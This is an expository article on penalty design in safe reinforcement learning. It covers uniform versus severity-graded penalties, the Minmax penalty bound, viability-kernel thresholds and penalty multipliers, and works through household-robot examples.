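# Graded unsafety in reinforcement learning: can one scalar penalty express that some harms are worse than others?

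## Penalties for unsafe states, and what grading them means

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building programs that make sequences of decisions and improve with experience. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. A designer who wants a household robot to fetch tea can write a rule that gives it reward for arriving with the tea, instead of specifying its movements. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. If the robot should also avoid certain events on the way, such as smashing a vase or scalding someone, the designer usually subtracts reward when they happen. She then has to decide how large each penalty should be, and it is far from obvious that penalties alone can convey how much worse it is to scald someone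 than to smash a vase.

### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model, presented in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is still standing. In each state, the agent can choose from a set of actions. An action may not have its intended effect, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The model also specifies a reward for each step. An MDP assumes that the agent can see the full state, which a real robot with a camera usually can't, but this assumption keeps the calculations manageable.

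A policy is a rule that assigns each state either a single action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action (a stochastic policy). Policies can be compared by their return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less.

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's illustration γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. It shrinks penalties in the same way, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty for a harm 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its nominal value.

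Many tasks end in a terminal (or absorbing) state, which the agent cannot leave and in which it receives no further reward. The run from the start to a terminal state is an episode. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can produce a different return in each episode, so policies are compared by expected return, the average over all possible episodes weighted by their probabilities. If a policy has a 0.3 chance of ending in a state with a penalty of 10, that possibility lowers its expected return by 3. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A theorem about optimal policies does not cover an agent that has only partly learned its task, and the difference between the two matters a good deal in practice.

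### Why designers penalise unsafe states

An unsafe state is one the designer wants the agent never to enter. The mildest way to discourage entering it is to give no reward there. *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a car that receives 10 points for reaching its destination and 5 for stopping at a red light. A car that runs the light still receives the 10 points, with no signal that running it was bad. Arguably, a worse fault is that the scheme gives more reward for routes with more red lights. The paper instead proposes an explicit penalty of −20 for running the light, which makes the trip's total reward negative.

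A penalty alone is not enough, because a robot can avoid breaking anything by never moving. In *RLVP* (2026), task success fell to zero in every training run when the task reward was removed and only the penalty was left. The agent therefore has to weigh the penalty against a task reward, so the penalty's size matters. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) explain that if the penalty is too small, the agent will enter unsafe states whenever a shortcut through them increases its total reward, and if it is too large, learning takes longer. They also proved that a certain class of MDPs has a deterrence threshold, a penalty size above which every optimal policy puts avoiding harm before task reward.

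The training method can also limit the effect of a penalty's size, independently of the environment. *TAP* (2026) studies agents that learn real-world tasks through GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. Once the penalty dominates that spread, the rescaling cancels nearly all of any further increase. The theory of penalties mostly concerns what is optimal under a given reward, and training with a method like GRPO may not be very sensitive to the penalty size derived from that theory.

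Working systems often use very few distinct penalties. In *CaRL* (2025), a project on teaching simulated cars to drive, the car earns reward at each step for the share of its route that it completes, and six events end the episode. Colliding or running a red light carries a penalty of 1.0. The other four events, which include leaving the road and running a stop sign, carry no penalty beyond the loss of future reward. The collision rule applies to any object, so hitting a traffic cone carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. *CRAFT* (2026), another driving project, uses more penalties. It has one for the first collision, others for red lights and stop signs, and one for every step in the wrong lane or off the route, so the designer can at least set the penalty for each violation separately.

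A uniform penalty gives every unsafe state the same negative reward. For a graded penalty, the designer first sorts the unsafe states into severity classes, such as property damage and injury to a person, and gives each class its own negative reward. Either way, the reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, and the agent adds all its rewards into one total.

Putting safety into the reward rests on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that anything we might mean by a goal or purpose can be captured as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that, on their reading, the claim is true if and only if the designer's preferences obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, and the fifth is a condition on how preferences carry over time.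 Continuity, one of the classical four, is the most relevant to harm. If a designer ranks an undamaged home above a broken vase, and a broken vase above an injured person, continuity requires that she find some gamble between the undamaged home and the injury exactly as good as breaking the vase for certain. A designer who would refuse every such gamble, however small the chance of injury, has a goal that no single reward can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals that cannot be compared or measured against each other.

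### The vase and the baby

Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis as a reason to look for a better reward function before trying anything else. Their method treats every unsafe state as maximally unsafe, which they list as a limitation, noting that "breaking a vase" is less unsafe than "hitting a baby". Under a uniform penalty, a policy that breaks a vase in one episode out of ten is penalized as much as one that hits a baby equally often. Further training won't teach the agent to prefer breaking the vase, because its reward doesn't distinguish the two. Giving them different penalties fixes that, but it is then unclear whether the proven deterrence still holds.

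Researchers have proposed three ways to let an agent know that some harms are worse.

- **Weights.** The designer keeps one scalar reward and multiplies the penalty for each severity class by a severity weight, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest and as *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does with a ladder of ever larger penalties.
- **Strict priority.** The designer ranks the classes so that any reduction in the chance of a worse harm outranks every gain lower down, an ordering that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) represents with a list of numbers in order of importance.
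- **Separate limits.** The designer takes harm out of the reward and sets a risk limit for each class, a ceiling on its probability or expected amount, and the agent earns what it can within those ceilings.

The dispute between the first of these and the other two is partly about the reward hypothesis itself. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that this generality makes scalar reward the better foundation. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply contesting this view.

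A small example is enough to make the three disagree. A household robot has to finish a chore and chooses once between two actions.

| Action | Possible harm | Chance of that harm | Reward if the harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a vase breaks | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | a person suffers an injury | 0.1 | −1 |

Action B earns −1 when it goes well because it is slower. If a harm occurs, the episode ends and the robot receives the penalty for that unsafe state instead of the reward in the last column. Action A never injures anyone, and action B never breaks the vase. The robot cannot refuse the chore, so every choice carries some risk. This is a very small MDP, with one state in which the robot decides and a terminal state for each way the chore can end. It has only two deterministic policies, "take A" and "take B", and discounting has no effect because each episode contains a single reward.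 The designer still has to supply the penalties for the broken vase and the injury, or find some other way to tell the robot what she wants.

### Severity and likelihood

The table shows only how often things go wrong and how long the chore takes, not how bad the harms are. The injury is worse than the broken vase, even though it is one-fifth as likely.

Safety regulators routinely keep these two quantities separate. National authorities in the European Union assess dangerous products using the criteria in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024. Its annex defines four levels of severity. A level 1 injury needs first aid at most and normally leaves no trace. A level 2 injury may require a hospital visit, and the person recovers more or less fully within six months. A level 3 injury normally requires a hospital stay and either has effects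 that last more than six months or causes a permanent loss of function. A level 4 injury could kill, or leaves a disability of more than about 10%. A parallel column grades harm to other interests, which can include property and the environment, mainly by how hard the damage is to reverse.

Likelihood has its own scale of eight bands, from "very frequent" (50% or more) to "extremely rare" (one in a million or less). To place a product on it, the authorities break the path to harm into steps, estimate a probability for each step and multiply them. If a robot's arm swings wide one time in five, and someone is standing within reach on half of those occasions, the chance of a blow is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The calculation is the same whether the blow leaves a bruise or a fractured skull.

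The authorities grade severity and probability separately, then combine them using a grid. A life-threatening harm counts as a "serious" risk once its probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. A minor harm is never rated "serious", even if it is more likely than not, but it can be rated "high", the same rating as a life-threatening harm with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. So the grid lets higher probability make up for lower severity, up to a limit.

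Expected return also combines severity and probability, by multiplying the chance of a harm by its penalty, but without those bounds. A penalty of 100 with a chance of 0.01 and a certain penalty of 1 each reduce expected return by 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. Expected return also adds up the penalties for different harms, whereas authorities who find several harm scenarios for one product use the highest rating among them.

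Frequency and severity also differ in where an agent could learn them. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and catalogued 178 separate risks. Where they could, they graded each risk's frequency from "guaranteed" to "very rare"; on that scale the vase's 0.5 is "common" and the injury's 0.1 is "uncommon". They call frequency internal to the MDP because the transition probabilities determine it, so a robot that tried both actions often enough could estimate it without help. Severity is external because it depends on what the states stand for in the real world. That meaning is lost when a designer turns a problem into an MDP, which leaves "vase broken" and "person injured" as two terminal states with different labels.

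Their severity scale has five grades: none, low, medium, high and fatal. Of the 178 risks, 67 had no severity, since they came from abstract test problems such as grid worlds, and 22 were fatal. The scale is awkward for the vase because it defines harm relative to whatever suffers it. "Fatal" covers both the death of a human and the destruction of an object, while a serious injury to a person is only "high". Read literally, the scale ranks smashing a vase as worse than breaking a person's hip. The reviewers evidently didn't intend this, since they class broken bottles left on a path as low severity. Still, a designer can't simply take her penalties from a scale of this kind, and has to judge for herself how a vase compares with a person.

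## How large a single penalty must be to deter harm

The designer's simplest option is to give the broken vase and the injury the same penalty. Call its size p, so that either harm brings the robot a reward of −p. Half of the episodes under action A end with a broken vase and the other half earn nothing, so A has an expected return of −0.5p. Under action B, nine episodes in ten cost the robot 1 for being slow and the tenth ends in an injury, which makes the expected return −0.9 − 0.1p. B has the higher return when

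$$-0.9 - 0.1p > -0.5p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{0.9}{0.4} = 2.25.$$

The robot takes A at a penalty of 2 and B at a penalty of 3, and increasing the penalty further does not change its choice. The deterrence threshold for this problem is 2.25.

The same calculation works for any two policies in a task without discounting. Suppose the riskier policy earns ΔW more in ordinary reward (everything except penalties) and its chance of harm is higher by Δh. The agent prefers the safer policy exactly when the penalty p is greater than ΔW/Δh. So the penalty has to be large if the riskier policy earns much more reward or is only slightly more likely to cause harm. Even a small task has too many policies to compare in pairs, so a useful theorem has to give one penalty that is large enough for every pair.

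### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived such a penalty, called the Minmax penalty, for undiscounted tasks in which every harm ends the episode. They call a policy proper if it is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually. They assume that the returns of all other policies have no lower limit, so the robot gains nothing by standing still forever.

They define a safe policy as one that, from every non-absorbing state, has the lowest chance of ending in an unsafe state that any proper deterministic policy can achieve. This standard is relative, and it counts the total chance of harm of any kind. In the household example, B is the safe policy even though it injures someone in one chore out of ten, because the only alternative breaks a vase in five out of ten. Over 100 chores, a robot with a uniform penalty of 2 breaks about 50 vases and hurts nobody, while a robot with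 a penalty of 3 injures about ten people. A designer who raises the uniform penalty out of caution can therefore cause the injuries she most wanted to prevent.

The size of the Minmax penalty depends on two properties of the environment. One is the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps before the agent reaches an absorbing state, over all starting states and all proper policies:

$$D = \max_{s}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,T \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

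Here T is the number of steps the episode takes. The other is the controllability C, which measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, find the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs:

$$C = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\,\max_{s}\; \left| P^{\pi_1}_s(\text{safe}) - P^{\pi_2}_s(\text{safe}) \right|$$

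If the task rewards lie between R_MIN and R_MAX, the Minmax penalty is

$$\bar{R}_{MIN} = \min\left\{ R_{MIN},\; (R_{MIN} - R_{MAX})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}.$$

The formula gives the penalty as a negative reward, so the penalty's size is that number without the sign. In the household example, every episode lasts one step, so D = 1. The chances of ending safely are 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B, so C = 0.4. The rewards run from −1 to 0, so the formula gives −1/0.4 = −2.5. Any penalty larger than 2.5 is guaranteed to make every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are within that range.

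The proof is by contradiction, and in slightly tidied form it goes as follows.

1. Suppose an optimal policy is not safe. Then a safe policy has a lower chance of harm from at least one state. Choose the state where the two policies differ most. By the definition of C, they differ there by at least C.
2. Split each policy's expected return from that state into its ordinary reward and its expected penalty, which is p times its chance of harm. Switching to the safe policy saves the agent at least pC in expected penalties.
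3. Now bound what the switch can cost. Episodes last at most D steps on average, so the supposedly optimal policy earns at most D × R_MAX in ordinary reward and the safe policy earns at least D × R_MIN. The agent gives up at most D × (R_MAX − R_MIN).
4. If p is greater than (R_MAX − R_MIN)D/C, the saving is greater than the cost. The safe policy then has the higher return, so the other policy was not optimal after all.

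The third step requires the range of rewards to include zero, a condition that the theorem doesn't mention. If every reward is negative, a short episode can earn more than D × R_MAX, and the bound fails. For example, a robot might receive a reward of −1 for every step, with the safe goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away. The largest and smallest rewards are both −1, so the formula gives a penalty of 1. But even a penalty of 1.5 wouldn't deter the robot, because entering the unsafe state would give a total of −1.5, while walking to the goal would give −2. The missing condition doesn't cause problems in practice, because the learning algorithm that accompanies the theorem starts both R_MIN and R_MAX at 0, which keeps zero in the range.

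A more practical worry is the size of D, which takes the maximum over all proper policies, including ones that no sensible agent would follow. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a wall at one end and the exit at the other, and it slips and moves the wrong way one time in ten. Walking from the wall towards the exit takes about six steps on average. Always walking away from the exit is also a proper policy, because slips will eventually carry the robot out, but its expected duration is about 83,000 steps. D is therefore about 83,000, and the formula multiplies the penalty by that amount.

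### A chain of four states

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s0, s1 is unsafe, s2 lies between the start and the goal, and s3 is the goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the episode ends. From s0, the first action leads to s2 and the second to s1, but with probability q either action takes the agent to the other of these two states. From s2, both actions reach the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leave the agent in s2.

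When q = 0, the harmful path is a shortcut. The agent can end the episode in one step by entering s1 or in two steps by going through s2, so the penalty for s1 must be greater than 2. The formula gives the same threshold, because D = 2, C = 1 and the rewards span a range of 1.

The formula and the exact threshold no longer agree once moves can go wrong. From s0, both actions lead to the same two outcomes with different odds, so the agent's choice depends only on which outcome it prefers. If it goes through s2, it loses 1 on the first step and then 1/(1 − q) on average getting out of s2. The exact threshold is therefore 1 + 1/(1 − q). For q below 0.5, D is still 2 and C is 1 − 2q, so the formula gives 2/(1 − 2q).

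| Chance q that a move goes wrong | Exact threshold | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 100 |

As q approaches 0.5, the formula grows without limit while the exact threshold approaches 3. The two actions become nearly identical, so the differences in their chances of harm and in their ordinary rewards both shrink. The proof includes the shrinking difference in harm but keeps the difference in rewards at its worst possible value.

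Nangue Tasse and colleagues also computed optimal policies for this chain with penalties based on D alone and on 1/C alone. Neither penalty was always large enough. D alone did worst, while 1/C alone was sufficient when q was close to 0.5. They suggested that controllability may be the more critical factor in designing safe agents, but the exact threshold makes this doubtful. D alone falls short for every q above zero, but never by more than 1. 1/C alone works near 0.5 because it goes to infinity there, but it is far too small when q is close to 1.

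### Whether milder penalties always fail

In the first version of the theorem, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claimed that if every unsafe state carries a penalty milder than the Minmax penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The formula would then give the exact threshold, and they called it a strict bound.

The household example refutes this. With a penalty of 2.4, below 2.5, A has an expected return of −1.2 and B has −1.14, so the robot takes B, the safe policy. The chain is also a counterexample, since at q = 0.25 a penalty of 3 deters the agent although the formula requires 4.

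The claim is wrong even if it means only that a milder penalty fails for at least some task rewards in the given range. The household example already uses the least favourable rewards between −1 and 0, with the whole loss falling on the safe action, and a penalty of 2.25 is still enough. The formula overshoots because it deducts the full 1 for B, while the robot loses that 1 only in the 90% of episodes in which nobody gets hurt. The bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a designer can still use it to be sure that her penalty is large enough.

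The theory has since changed in this direction. The Reinforcement Learning Conference's *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW)* accepted the paper for its August 2024 meeting, and on the poster Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. D and C now only give a lower and an upper bound on it. Under this definition, the Minmax penalty in the household example is 2.25, and the old formula's 2.5 is a safe overestimate. They also state that an agent can learn D and C by evaluating policies, but that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The number of policies could be one source of difficulty, since a robot with four actions in each of 50 states has about 10^30 deterministic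 policies. On their code page, they still describe the penalty as the strict upper bound.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper, shifts the emphasis from the bound to the algorithm. It uses the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty, and its abstract does not claim an exact threshold. The rule dates from the first version of ROSARL, which uses the difference in values in place of D × (R_MAX − R_MIN) and sets C to 1, its value in a deterministic environment. In the household example, the formula with C = 1 gives a penalty of 1, which is too small to deter A, so the rule depends on the estimate growing as the agent runs into harm.

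### Policies with equal or nearly equal risk

Another problem with the definition of controllability is that it takes the smallest difference in the chance of harm over all pairs of distinct policies, and two distinct policies can easily carry the same risk. For example, if a robot can walk around an empty table on either side without endangering anything, the two routes have the same chance of harm. Read strictly, the definition then makes C zero, and the formula is undefined because it divides by C.

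The four-state chain already has this problem. Its two actions are interchangeable in s2, so policies that differ only there are equally risky. Nangue Tasse and colleagues handle this by treating only two of the policies as relevant. That works for the chain, where the discarded policies behave identically to the ones that remain, but it isn't enough for the table, where the two routes pass through different states.

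The repair is to replace C with the probability gap, the smallest non-zero difference between two deterministic policies in their chance of harm. The proof still works because it only compares an unsafe policy with a safe one, and their chances of harm must differ. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the gap is greater than zero as long as some of them are riskier than others. The gap must be between deterministic policies because random mixtures can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, an agent that takes B almost always and A once in a million chores has nearly the same risk as one that always takes B. Excluding mixtures does not weaken the result, because a mixture is optimal only if every action in it is optimal too.

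However, small gaps in harm probability can raise the penalty actually needed, as well as the bound. The household robot might have a third action that causes harm with probability 0.101 and otherwise earns 0. Before the penalty, this action earns 0.9 more per chore than B on average, but it causes one more harm per thousand chores. The probability gap drops from 0.4 to 0.001, so the bound rises from 2.5 to 1,000 and the exact threshold from 2.25 to 900. At a penalty of 500, the third action has an expected return of −50.5, against −50.9 for B, so the robot takes the extra risk.

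A penalty too small to meet the deterrence guarantee may still be acceptable to the designer. An agent with a penalty of 500 avoids harm whenever it can do so without giving up too much task reward, and many people would accept one additional broken vase per thousand chores in return for faster work. The guarantee is stricter because it requires the agent to give up any amount of task reward for any reduction in the chance of harm. Most of the penalty is needed to deter the last small part of the avoidable risk.

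### Harm that comes late

The Minmax theorem leaves out discounting. In a discounted task, a penalty counts for less when the harm occurs long after the agent's mistake. For example, if a driver is going too fast, hitting a pedestrian can become unavoidable before it happens. The penalty for the collision must be large enough, even after discounting, to make the driver slow down several seconds earlier.

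In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be. They use a concept from control theory called the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The speeding car is outside the kernel although it hasn't crashed. Their main theorem covers deterministic environments, so an agent outside the kernel is certain to fail, and they assume it fails within a fixed number of steps, T_f.

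The argument compares the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it. Suppose the agent has just left. It can collect at most R_U per step, the highest reward available outside the kernel, over at most T_f + 1 steps. The failure then costs it p, discounted by no more than γ raised to the power T_f. The value of a state is the highest expected return the agent can obtain from it, so outside the kernel no state has a value above

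$$R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; p\,\gamma^{T_f}.$$

An agent that stays in the kernel can count on at least inf V, the lowest value of any state there for an agent that never leaves. The step across the boundary also brings a reward, so let R_out be the highest reward for any step that leads outside the kernel and R_in the lowest for any step that leads into it or stays there. Leaving is never worthwhile if R_out plus the discounted best case outside is less than R_in plus the discounted worst case inside. Solving this inequality for p gives the threshold:

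$$p^{*} = \left[\, R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{out}-R_{in}}{\gamma} - \inf V \,\right]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

Above p*, every optimal policy stays in the kernel. Like the Minmax formula, this bound is sufficient, but a smaller penalty may be enough. Both formulas take the largest ordinary reward the agent could gain from misbehaving and divide it by the share of the penalty that affects the agent's choice. For the Minmax penalty, that share is C, because the agent's choice changes its chance of incurring the penalty by only C. For p*, the share is γ raised to the power T_f, because the penalty arrives later and is discounted.

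If rewards lie between 0 and 1, failure follows within ten steps of leaving the kernel, and inf V = 0 (the most cautious assumption), the threshold is about 13 with a discount factor of 0.99, 23 with 0.9, and 4,100 with 0.5. The threshold rises because a more short-sighted agent discounts the later penalty more heavily. At a discount factor of 0.5, a penalty ten steps away has only about a thousandth of its original value when the agent makes its choice. The agent also discounts the rewards it would collect on the way to failure, so it has less to gain by leaving the kernel. The discounted penalty therefore only has to be about 4 at a discount factor of 0.5, compared with about 11.5 at 0.99, but the penalty itself must be far larger.

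This means she can lower the threshold without changing the penalty, by raising the reward inside the kernel. If the agent earns at least 0.1 on every step there, then at a discount factor of 0.99, inf V rises to 10 and the threshold drops from 13 to about 1.5. Designers of simulated walking robots often do something similar by adding a constant "alive bonus" for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed this bonus from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective.

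Thomas and colleagues prove a similar lemma, again for deterministic environments. They call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation, and they assume that the violation comes within H* steps. Instead of paying one penalty, their agent stays in the unsafe state forever and loses c on every step. (They write C for this cost, which has nothing to do with controllability.) Safe actions have higher values than unsafe ones whenever

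$$c > \frac{r_{max}-r_{min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{max}.$$

The per-step costs look much smaller than the penalties above, but they add up.

| Discount factor | Share of a penalty left after 10 steps | Single penalty (Massiani and colleagues) | Cost per step (Thomas and colleagues) | The same cost as a single sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 13 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 23 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4,100 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

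The remaining differences are only in how steps and rewards are counted. Massiani and colleagues allow for one more step before failure and for a task reward on the failure step. At a discount factor of 0.5, the extra step alone doubles the result.

### What a larger penalty changes

Massiani and colleagues also show that setting the penalty above the threshold does no harm, at least in theory. The optimal policy then never leaves the kernel, so it never incurs the penalty. States inside the kernel have the same values as they would if the designer had forbidden failure outright, and those values don't depend on p. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, penalties of 13 and of a million produce the same optimal behaviour from any state in the kernel. Outside the kernel, values keep falling as the penalty grows. In continuous time, this means that a single cut-off can separate the values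 of states inside the kernel from those outside, so the designer can identify the kernel from the value function.

This result matters because designers can seldom calculate the threshold. They would need to know the kernel, the time to failure and the lowest value inside the kernel, and Massiani and colleagues accept that the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute. If a larger penalty works just as well, a rough overestimate is enough. They still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during training.

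The theorem's weakest point is probably its assumption that a single T_f exists. In many smooth models of motion, a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. For example, a pole tipped slightly past the point of recovery falls very slowly at first, and the closer it starts to that point, the longer it takes to fall. No finite T_f covers every case, so the formula gives no finite penalty. *Safe Value Functions* responds that such models may be good enough for control and still be wrong about the time to failure, because their predictions that it can be unlimited often don't match observation.

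This theory does not apply to the household robot, because both of its actions can cause harm. No policy is certain to avoid failure, so the viability kernel is empty. The optimal policy sometimes incurs the penalty, so its expected return depends on the penalty's size. B has an expected return of −1.15 with a penalty of 2.5, and −100.9 with a penalty of 1,000. The robot makes the same choice in both cases, and the Minmax guarantee covers only that choice.

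Chance and delay can also act together. Suppose B's slowness immediately and with certainty reduces the robot's reward by 1, while any harm from A or B appears ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, only 35% of the penalty counts at the moment of choice, and only 40% of that depends on which action the robot takes. The penalty must therefore exceed 1/(0.4 × 0.35), or about 7.2. Neither theorem covers this case, but the calculation is simple with only two policies. The situation is much less clear for agents that don't know how chance will interfere with their actions. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), learning policies that robustly satisfy safety constraints under unknown disturbances is still an open problem.

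Both theorems concern penalties above a threshold and reveal little about those below it. Researchers in automated planning, where a program usually computes a policy from a model of the environment, have met the same difficulty with dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. In 2012 Kolobov and colleagues proposed a finite penalty for entering a dead end. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) repeats an objection to this method, that the link between the penalty and the resulting chance of failure is unclear. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel likewise write that tuning a failure penalty gives the operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency.

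The household example shows a smaller version of the same problem. As the designer raises the uniform penalty from 0, the robot's chance of causing harm stays at 0.5 until the penalty reaches 2.25, and is 0.1 at every higher penalty. No penalty would reliably produce a chance of 0.3. At exactly 2.25 the two actions have equal returns, so the robot could take each of them half the time and cause harm in 30% of episodes, but it would have no reason to prefer that mixture to any other.

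## The case that weights on one penalty are enough

A uniform penalty above 2.25 makes the household robot take action B, and one chore in ten then ends in an injury. The obvious remedy is to penalize the injury more heavily than the broken vase. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest doing this by multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each level of unsafety, though they give the idea only a few sentences in a discussion of their method's limitations. The idea is attractive because, if the right weights exist, a designer can rank harms as she likes and still train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

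Suppose breaking the vase keeps the Minmax penalty of 2.5 and the injury has a severity weight of 10, so its penalty is 25. Action A then has an expected return of −0.5 × 2.5 = −1.25, and B has −0.9 − 0.1 × 25 = −3.4. The robot takes A, which breaks vases but hurts nobody. Any weight above 1.4 would give the same result, because the robot takes A whenever the penalty for injury is above 3.5.

That figure depends on the size of the base penalty, though. Say the designer picks a weight of 1.44 and then, to be careful, multiplies both penalties by ten. The penalty is now 25 for breaking the vase and 36 for injuring a person. A has an expected return of −12.5 and B has −4.5, so the robot goes back to choosing B and injuring people. B's slowness counted heavily against it when the penalties were small, but it hardly matters now, and a vase breaks five times as often under A as a person gets hurt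 under B. A weight of 5 or more is enough at any base penalty. So to choose a weight, the designer has to know how likely the harms are as well as how severe.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect small weights to produce policies that pass close to hazards, and large weights to produce the safest policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. This fits their results in a grid world with a patch of lava next to the agent's starting position. As they made the agent's moves less reliable, it learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths. Similarly, suppose a household robot can take a shortcut past a shelf of vases that saves six steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, but adds 2 percentage points to its chance of breaking a vase. The two paths are equally good when the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.6/0.02 = 30, so the robot takes the shortcut if that penalty is 20 and the longer path if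 it is 40.

This prediction is about how each harm compares with the task, not with other harms. If the designer gives vases a weight below 1, the robot can work faster at some risk to them, but the penalty is no longer guaranteed to deter it from breaking them.

### Penalties spaced by the longest detour

The proposal has no rule for choosing the weights, and the algorithm in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' 2026 paper still gives every unsafe transition the same learned penalty. Leahy, Mann and Serlin give a rule in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to reach a region with a particular label, and it may pass through other labelled regions on the way. They penalise each worse kind of behaviour C_p times as heavily as the one below it, and they call C_p the penalty multiplier. With a reward of −0.1 per step and C_p = 50, the rewards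 are as follows.

| Event | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary step | step reward | −0.1 |
| Passing through a bad region | C_p × step reward | −5 |
| Passing through one of the worst regions | C_p² × step reward | −250 |
| Ending the episode in a bad place | C_p² × step reward | −250 |
| Ending the episode in the worst place | C_p³ × step reward | −12,500 |

The proof has one more level, for an episode that never ends, and its penalty here would be 625,000. Without penalties for ending badly, the agent could stop early in the wrong place to avoid the penalties it would incur on the way to the right one.

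In a deterministic environment, C_p is the number of steps the agent may take on a detour to avoid an undesirable region. To calculate it, the designer takes every pair of regions and every label, and finds the shortest path between the two regions that enters as few regions with that label as possible, then does the same for regions without the label. C_p must be at least as large as the longest of these paths.

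The proof uses the fact that no optimal path is longer than C_p. If C_p is 50, a path through ordinary states has a total penalty of at most 50 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the penalty for passing through one bad region. A path made up entirely of bad regions has a total penalty of at most 50 × 5 = 250, which equals the penalty for a single region of the worst kind. So even the longest detour is penalized no more than the smallest violation one level up. When the detour has the maximum length, the two penalties are equal and the agent is indifferent, but a multiplier of 51 would break the tie.

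Suppose a robot has three routes to the kitchen. The first takes 45 steps and crosses no unsafe region. The second takes 10 steps, one of them over a freshly varnished patch of floor (a bad region). The third takes 5 steps, one of them across a mat where a baby is playing (one of the worst regions).

- The clear route costs 45 × 0.1 = 4.5.
- The varnish route costs 9 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.9.
- The baby's mat route costs 4 × 0.1 + 250 = 250.4.

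The robot takes the clear route if it can. If someone blocks that route, it crosses the varnish. These penalties do imply an exchange rate, because crossing the mat once carries the same penalty as crossing varnish 50 times. But the robot never has to make that trade, because no sensible route in this house crosses varnish 51 times. The core of the argument for weights is that a finite penalty can act like an absolute priority, as long as the lesser harms possible in the environment never add up to more than the greater one.

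Leahy, Mann and Serlin apply these penalties to two kinds of safety. Under minimum violation, the agent enters as few unwanted regions as it can and treats them all as equally bad, much as it would under a uniform penalty. Under prioritized safety, it first avoids the regions that the task explicitly forbids, even if that requires a long detour, and then enters as few of the others as it can. They prove that their rewards produce both kinds of behaviour, but the proofs assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, which they say "can easily be relaxed in practice".

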